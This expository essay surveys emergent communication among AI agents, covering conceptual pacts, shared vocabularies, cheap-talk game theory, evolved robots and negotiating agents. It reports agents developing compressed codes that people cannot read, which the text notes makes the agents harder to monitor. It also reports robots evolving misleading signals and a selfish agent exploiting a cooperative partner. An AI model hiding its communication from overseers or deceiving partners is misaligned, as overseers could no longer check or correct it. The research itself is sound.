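People who repeatedly describe the same odd shape to each other soon shorten the description, for example from "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur" to "the dinosaur". Psychologists call such an agreement between two partners a *conceptual pact*. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents also form these pacts.

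Forty-five pairs of GPT-5 agents played a game adapted from one that 42 pairs of people had played. One player sees a board of 20 shapes with one highlighted, and describes that shape so that the other can pick it out. A correct choice earns 1 point and the players swap roles, while a wrong choice loses 2 points and the round continues. The agents identified shapes by two-letter tags, which the describer was not allowed to reveal.

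| | People | GPT-5 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds per pair | 78.3 | 20.1 |
| Messages per round | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Words per message | 7 | 57 |
| Words per round | 21 | 129 |
| Success rate | 99.8% | 95.0% |

People's descriptions became shorter, and partners increasingly used the same words. The agents' descriptions were long from the first round and stayed long.

The agents also used nearly the same words as their partners, but this agreement came from the model's usual way of describing shapes, not from a shared code. Wang and colleagues tested this by building artificial pairs, combining what one agent wrote with what an agent from a different pair wrote about the same shape at a similar point in the game. The wording in these pairs matched about as closely as in real pairs, although the agents had never talked to each other. When the researchers did the same with people, the artificial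 pairs matched much less well than the real ones, and the gap widened as the game went on.

The scoring did not penalize long messages, so the agents lost nothing by being wordy. People weren't penalized for length either, but speaking takes effort and listening takes time. Wang and colleagues cite research from 2026 in which models formed short conventions only when their training both rewarded success and penalized message length. The networks that Chaabouni and colleagues trained in 2019 followed the same pattern, although they had never seen a human language.

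Other differences may also have contributed. A session ended as soon as an agent revealed a tag, so the agents played only about as many rounds as there were shapes on the board. People referred to each shape about four times per session on average, which gave them more opportunities to shorten its name. The researchers also tried 12 combinations of settings and picked the one with the most correct answers, which set the amount of text GPT-5 writes to "medium". And the agents had no postmortem to agree on names. We therefore can't tell from a comparison with GlossoGen how much of the difference comes from the pressure to be brief. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' own experiments are stronger evidence for the effect of that pressure.

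Designers can also reward short messages directly. In *When LLMs Develop Languages*, several agents invent compact notations for reasoning that people need not be able to read. The method keeps the notations that lead to correct answers with fewer tokens. Selecting for both success and length favours short signals for common meanings.

### Names that spread among agents

In most of these experiments, a few agents perform a task chosen to test them. *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (Henry Price and colleagues, 2026) instead tracks names that agents coined in 2,557,395 messages from 44,845 agents or accounts. The messages came from eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds and a public social network.

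Agents coined many names in every setting, but few became shared. Agents were more likely to adopt a name they had been exposed to, and adoption was highest close to the agent that had coined it. In the towns and on the social network, agents adopted shorter names more often. This fits the idea that brevity helps a signal spread, but the association may not be causal, because a name for a simple, everyday thing is likely to be short and popular for separate reasons.

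The names that spread across a town within hours mostly identified tools and proposals, which several agents have to refer to when they work together. When agents in one town tried to write outside their simulation, a burst of naming followed. Both findings suggest that agents coin and share names when they have something to organise, as one would expect from the naming game, but neither shows that the names helped them organise it.

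*Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) is a study of MoltBook, a social platform with more than 170,000 registered agents. As its title indicates, words can persist there without their meanings becoming settled. Agents on the platform founded a religious movement and called its followers "crustafarians", a word that more than 521 agents, about 0.3% of those registered, took up across over 80 communities. In the signalling game, both agents lose the reward when the response is wrong, which corrects differences in meaning. Agents chatting about crustafarians rarely lose anything if they understand the word differently.

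### New languages or compressed English

A code can look nothing like English, as "@D8fB" does, and still be English in another form. In the nineteenth century, telegraph companies charged by the word, so merchants used code books in which one word stood for a whole phrase. Their telegrams were unreadable without the book, which anyone could use to turn them back into ordinary sentences.

Some agents' language is closer to this than the headlines suggest. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) reported that up to half of the agents' messages in Emergence World, the experiment in which agents called independent reviewers "cold hands", became unintelligible to people. Baronchelli argues against the most dramatic reading of such reports, pointing out that some messages were compressed, while others relied on shared metaphors or used technical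 terms that did not clearly refer to anything. For example, "the ledger remembers" came to mean that an agent's past actions would count against it. The words and grammar are English, and an outsider lacks only the history behind the phrase. Some phrases went further and became patterns that agents used to make new expressions.

The evidence for a new language is stronger in GlossoGen. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that the agents' languages were compositional and *morphologically productive*, meaning that agents could form new words by regular rules. Agents using such a language can produce a word for something that has not come up before, which a fixed code book does not allow. New agents also learned the languages from use alone, so once the codes existed, they did not depend on an English glossary.

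The origin of these codes is less independent of human language. The agents needed a stage for agreeing on conventions, and they already had a language to do it in. They had also learned from human text that people abbreviate, number things and combine word parts. GlossoGen therefore shows that agents can abandon English when it is too slow, but not that they can create a language without already having one. Kirby and his co-authors see in the results a potential for cumulative cultural evolution, in which each generation builds on what earlier ones made. Researchers had previously observed this only in humans.

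Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) points out that people who can't read agents' messages will find it harder to monitor the agents, work out how they reached an answer, and take over from one of them.

Price and colleagues' follow-up experiments come closest to removing English from the comparison. They gave agents objects with no distinguishing features, so there was no English description to shorten. The agents still introduced labels, and separate populations settled on different ones. The need to tell the objects apart explains why the agents used labels, but not which ones they chose, just as the scout's task doesn't determine which colour means north.

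## When the agents' interests differ

A carrier that cannot see the load needs to know where it is, but the scout has a reason to help only if it gains when the carrier goes to the right site. Suppose the scout instead earns 1 when the carrier goes to the wrong site. If red meant north, the scout would show red for loads in the south, and once the carrier learned to go south on red, the scout would switch back. No code can last, and the carrier can do no better than guess. The interests of most pairs of agents fall between this case and common interest, and a coarser code can survive in those cases.

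### How much a biased sender can convey

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if it costs nothing to send, binds nobody and can't be checked. An employer learns nothing from an applicant who says "I'm a good worker", because a bad worker would say the same. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare contrasts this example with the model in Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), where the sender and receiver have different interests but some messages are still credible.

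In the standard case, the state is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The sender sees the state, and the receiver chooses an action, also between 0 and 1. The receiver's loss is the squared distance between the action and the state. The sender's loss is the squared distance between the action and a value b higher than the state, where b is the sender's *bias*. For example, the load may lie anywhere along a road one kilometre long. The carrier wants to stop at the load, and the scout wants the carrier to stop a distance b further on.

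Exact reports cannot last. If the scout's bias is 0.05 and the load is at 0.40, a scout the carrier trusted would report 0.45. If the carrier learned to subtract 0.05 from every report, the scout would report 0.50, and so on.

Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which interval the state is in. With b = 1/20, the most informative code has three signals.

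| Signal | Where the load is | Where the carrier stops |
|---|---|---|
| "Near" | 0 to 2/15 (0.133) | 0.067 |
| "Middle" | 2/15 to 7/15 (0.467) | 0.300 |
| "Far" | 7/15 to 1 | 0.733 |

The scout now has no reason to exaggerate. If the load is at 0.40, it wants the carrier to stop at 0.45. "Middle" brings the carrier to 0.300, which is 0.15 short, but "far" would take it 0.283 too far.

At a boundary, the scout must be equally happy with the signals on either side, so the point where it wants the carrier to stop must be halfway between the carrier's two possible stops. If the intervals before and after the boundary have lengths ℓ and ℓ′, the carrier stops either ℓ/2 before the boundary or ℓ′/2 beyond it, and the halfway point is (ℓ′ − ℓ)/4 beyond the boundary. The scout wants the carrier to stop b beyond the boundary, so (ℓ′ − ℓ)/4 = b, and each interval is 4b longer than the one before.

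With b = 1/20, each interval is 0.2 longer than the last. If the first has length ℓ, three intervals take up 3ℓ + 0.6, which equals the road's length of 1 when ℓ = 2/15. Four intervals would take up more than 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, so they do not fit. In general, a code with N signals is possible only if b is less than 1/(2N(N − 1)). Two signals require b to be below 1/4, so a sender with a bias of 1/4 or more can convey nothing.

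*On the Price of Transparency* (2023) gives the i-th boundary as i/N + 2bi(i − N). The table, calculated from this formula, shows how the best code gets coarser as interests diverge.

| Bias | Most signals possible | Boundaries | Receiver's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | None needed | 0 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.0033 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133, 0.467 | 0.0159 |
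| 0.10 | 2 | 0.300 | 0.0308 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.100 | 0.0608 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0.0833 |

As in Lewis's game, the agents can also get stuck with a less informative code, or with none. Crawford and Sobel showed, under some further assumptions, that both agents would prefer the code with the most signals if they could choose before the sender saw the state. Kono and Kandori (2021) found a counterexample to some statements in Crawford and Sobel's proof that such interval codes exist, but confirmed the theorem and published a corrected proof.

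The sender loses from this vagueness too. With b = 1/20, its average loss is 0.0184 with the three signals. If it could commit in advance to reporting the exact state, its loss would be b², or 0.0025, and the receiver would lose nothing. But once the sender sees the state, it gains by exaggerating, and the receiver knows this.

Bystanders can change how much a sender can convey. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) models a sender who also cares about witnesses. In one case, a witness raises the effective bias from δ to δ + δ². When δ = 0.08, this pushes the bias above the threshold of 1/12, so the sender can use two signals instead of three.

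### Robots that share food or compete for it

Selection can give evolved robots common or conflicting interests, depending on which robots' genes it copies. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007), simulated colonies of ten robots foraged in an arena three metres square, where food and poison both gave off red light and looked the same from a distance. A robot gained a point for each twentieth of a second at the food and lost a point for each at the poison. It could also switch on a blue light. Doing so didn't directly lower its score, but attracting others to the food could, because only eight robots could feed at once and they sometimes pushed one another away.

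Each colony had ten robots, which were either genetically identical or unrelated. The parents of each new generation came from either the best 20% of individual robots or the best 20% of colonies. Floreano and colleagues ran each of the four combinations 20 times for 500 generations, and compared the results with those of colonies whose blue lights did not work.

| Colony members | Selection among | Effect of the light on performance | What evolved |
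|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Colonies | Better | Light near food in 12 runs, near poison in 8 |
| Identical | Individuals | Better | Similar codes, but weaker warnings of poison |
| Unrelated | Colonies | Better | Similar codes, but weaker warnings of poison |
| Unrelated | Individuals | Worse | Light away from the food, which misled others |

When the robots in a colony are genetically identical, a robot that gives up its place at the food gives it to another with the same genes, so its genes lose nothing. When selection acts on whole colonies, a robot also benefits if the others eat well. Either condition was enough for a useful code to evolve.

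When colonies of identical robots were selected as a whole, those that signalled food scored 259.6 on average and those that signalled poison scored 197.0. Yet none of these colonies switched codes in the last 200 generations, because changing either the signal or the response alone would have made communication fail. Montes-Gonzalez used identical robots and team-level selection for his pairs because earlier studies had found that these conditions favour communication, and varied the need for information.

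In the fourth group, robots lit up when they were far from the food, but in 17 of the 20 runs the others still tended to approach blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that this attraction evolved first. Early robots lit up at random, so blue light was brighter near the food, where they gathered. Robots that followed the light ate more, and other robots could then exploit this response by lighting up elsewhere.

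*The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) examined these competing robots more closely. The study again used groups of ten unrelated robots, selected individually, and repeated the evolution 20 times. In one experiment, the robots had to light up at random half the time. Their light still indicated where the food was, because they gathered there, and after nine generations the robots were clearly attracted to the light.

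In the second experiment, the robots' lighting could evolve. Mitri and colleagues measured the information in the light on a scale from 0, when light was spread evenly around a robot, to 1, when it always came from a predictable direction relative to the food. The information reached about 0.12 in generation 16 and then fell sharply until generation 46. By the end, 61.5% of the robots never lit up near food. A cue had appeared, as it did among the simulated foragers on a ring, but here selection acted against it.

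The robots never completely hid the food's location. As blue light became a less reliable sign of food, other robots paid less attention to it, so a robot that lit up while eating attracted fewer rivals. Selection against lighting up near food became so weak that random mutations could maintain the behaviour. At the end, 11.2% of the robots still lit up more than half the time near food, and the robots remained slightly attracted to blue light on average.

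### Learning agents that bargain

The first results with agents that learn during their lifetimes suggested that conflict rules out a code. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), two neural networks had to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent had a private value, from 0 to 10, for each kind of item. They took turns proposing a division, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If neither accepted within a randomly chosen limit of 4 to 10 turns, both got nothing.

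Cao and colleagues varied whether the agents could see each other's proposals and whether they could send strings of symbols with no set meaning. The symbols were cheap talk, while a proposal was binding if the partner accepted it. Some agents earned the value of their own items, and others earned the joint total. The table shows the pair's joint value as a share of the maximum possible.

| Agents rewarded for | No channel | Symbols only | Symbols and visible proposals |
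|---|---|---|---|
| Their own items | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| The joint total | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The selfish agents did no better with symbols than without them. They mostly repeated a single symbol and took turns at random claiming everything. Visible, binding proposals did help them reach fair divisions.

When agents shared the joint reward, the second agent used the symbols to send information about its values, and the first combined this with its own values to make a proposal. A separate program could read 81% of the second agent's values from the messages, compared with 25% for selfish agents and 20% by chance. Communicating raised the reward only slightly. Even silent agents reached 95% of the maximum, partly because one agent can take every item it values at all.

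*Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) shows that partial cooperation can be enough for language to emerge, whereas Cao and colleagues had concluded that cooperation is necessary. In its main game, the receiver picks a point on a circle, and the sender and receiver each have their own target point. When the targets are 0 degrees apart, the agents have a common interest. When they are 180 degrees apart, every step towards one target is a step away from the other. Networks trained with standard methods communicated when their interests partly conflicted. They conveyed less as the angle grew and almost nothing from about 120 degrees, which fits Crawford and Sobel's theory.

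The same paper re-examines the negotiation game and attributes the failure to the game's rules, under which one agent gained by hiding its values. With a small change that let both agents benefit from communicating, selfish agents learned to communicate. The paper also distinguishes communication from manipulation, since a receiver that responds to every message may only be making itself worse off.

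### Language models with a stake in the answer

Language models can already talk, so the question is how much they reveal when doing so conflicts with their instructions. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the role of the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game. The researchers told each model the state, its bias and the payoff rule, and the model sent a short message. They tested 200 states at each level of bias and measured how much of the uncertainty about the state a message removed, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The averages below leave out Llama 3.3, which too often broke the required format.

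| Bias | Most informative stable code | Average of the models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models typically sent the true number plus their bias. Telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. When the researchers told the models how many intervals the best code had, the four reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four almost never did.

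This looks like honesty, or at least transparent exaggeration, but revealing everything also served the sender's interests. A receiver who took the number at face value would have ended up exactly where the sender wanted, but the receiver in this test was a statistical program that the researchers had fitted to each model's messages. It learned to subtract the bias, so the sender lost only b². At a bias of 0.12, that is 0.0144, compared with 0.0496 for the best interval code. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't show what models would do where vagueness would serve them better.

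In the laboratory experiments that Hasani Balyani and colleagues review, people passed on less information as their interests diverged, but often more than the theory's most informative equilibrium allows.

### What can keep signals honest

Biased agents can still have a precise code if lying loses them enough points. Suppose the scout and the carrier each earn 1 point when the carrier finds the load, but the scout earns another 2 whenever the carrier goes north. If the load is in the south, the scout earns 1 point by being honest and 2 by sending the carrier north. The lamp is therefore useless in a single meeting if the scout loses no points by using it. If the carrier tosses a coin instead, the scout averages 1.5 points and the carrier 0.5.

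If showing red, for north, costs the scout 1.2, the scout signals honestly. When the load is in the south, lying would leave it with 0.8, less than the 1 it gets for showing blue. When the load is in the north, showing red leaves it with 1.8 and showing blue with nothing. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) discusses such *separating* equilibria, in which senders with different information send different signals. The carrier now always finds the load, but the scout averages only 1.4, less than with no working code. A fine of more than 1 for lying would be better for the scout, because an honest scout never pays it and averages 2. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies penalties like this fine, which apply to the false report and not to the signal itself.

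Repeated interaction can keep the scout honest without a fine. Suppose the pair meet every day, the carrier always finds out whether the scout lied, and it ignores the lamp for good after a single lie. A lie earns the scout 1 extra today but loses it 0.5 on average on every later day. With a discount factor of γ, the later losses add up to 0.5γ/(1 − γ). This is at least 1 if γ is at least 2/3, so a sufficiently patient scout tells the truth.

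This punishment also hurts the carrier, who would go back to guessing, so after a lie both might prefer to forgive and start again. If the scout expects forgiveness, the threat no longer deters it. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies arrangements that avoid this problem. In Crawford and Sobel's standard case, the receiver in such arrangements chooses a compromise between what the two agents want. This compromise gives the receiver more of the gain from truth-telling than the sender.

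Reputation also requires agents to recognise one another, and a selfish agent can use that ability to earn more from a cooperative partner. Cao and colleagues trained a selfish agent in a community of ten partners, only one of which cared about the joint reward. When the selfish agent moved first and could see proposals, it earned 81% of the maximum it could have earned from that partner. When it could also tell its partners apart, it earned 96%.
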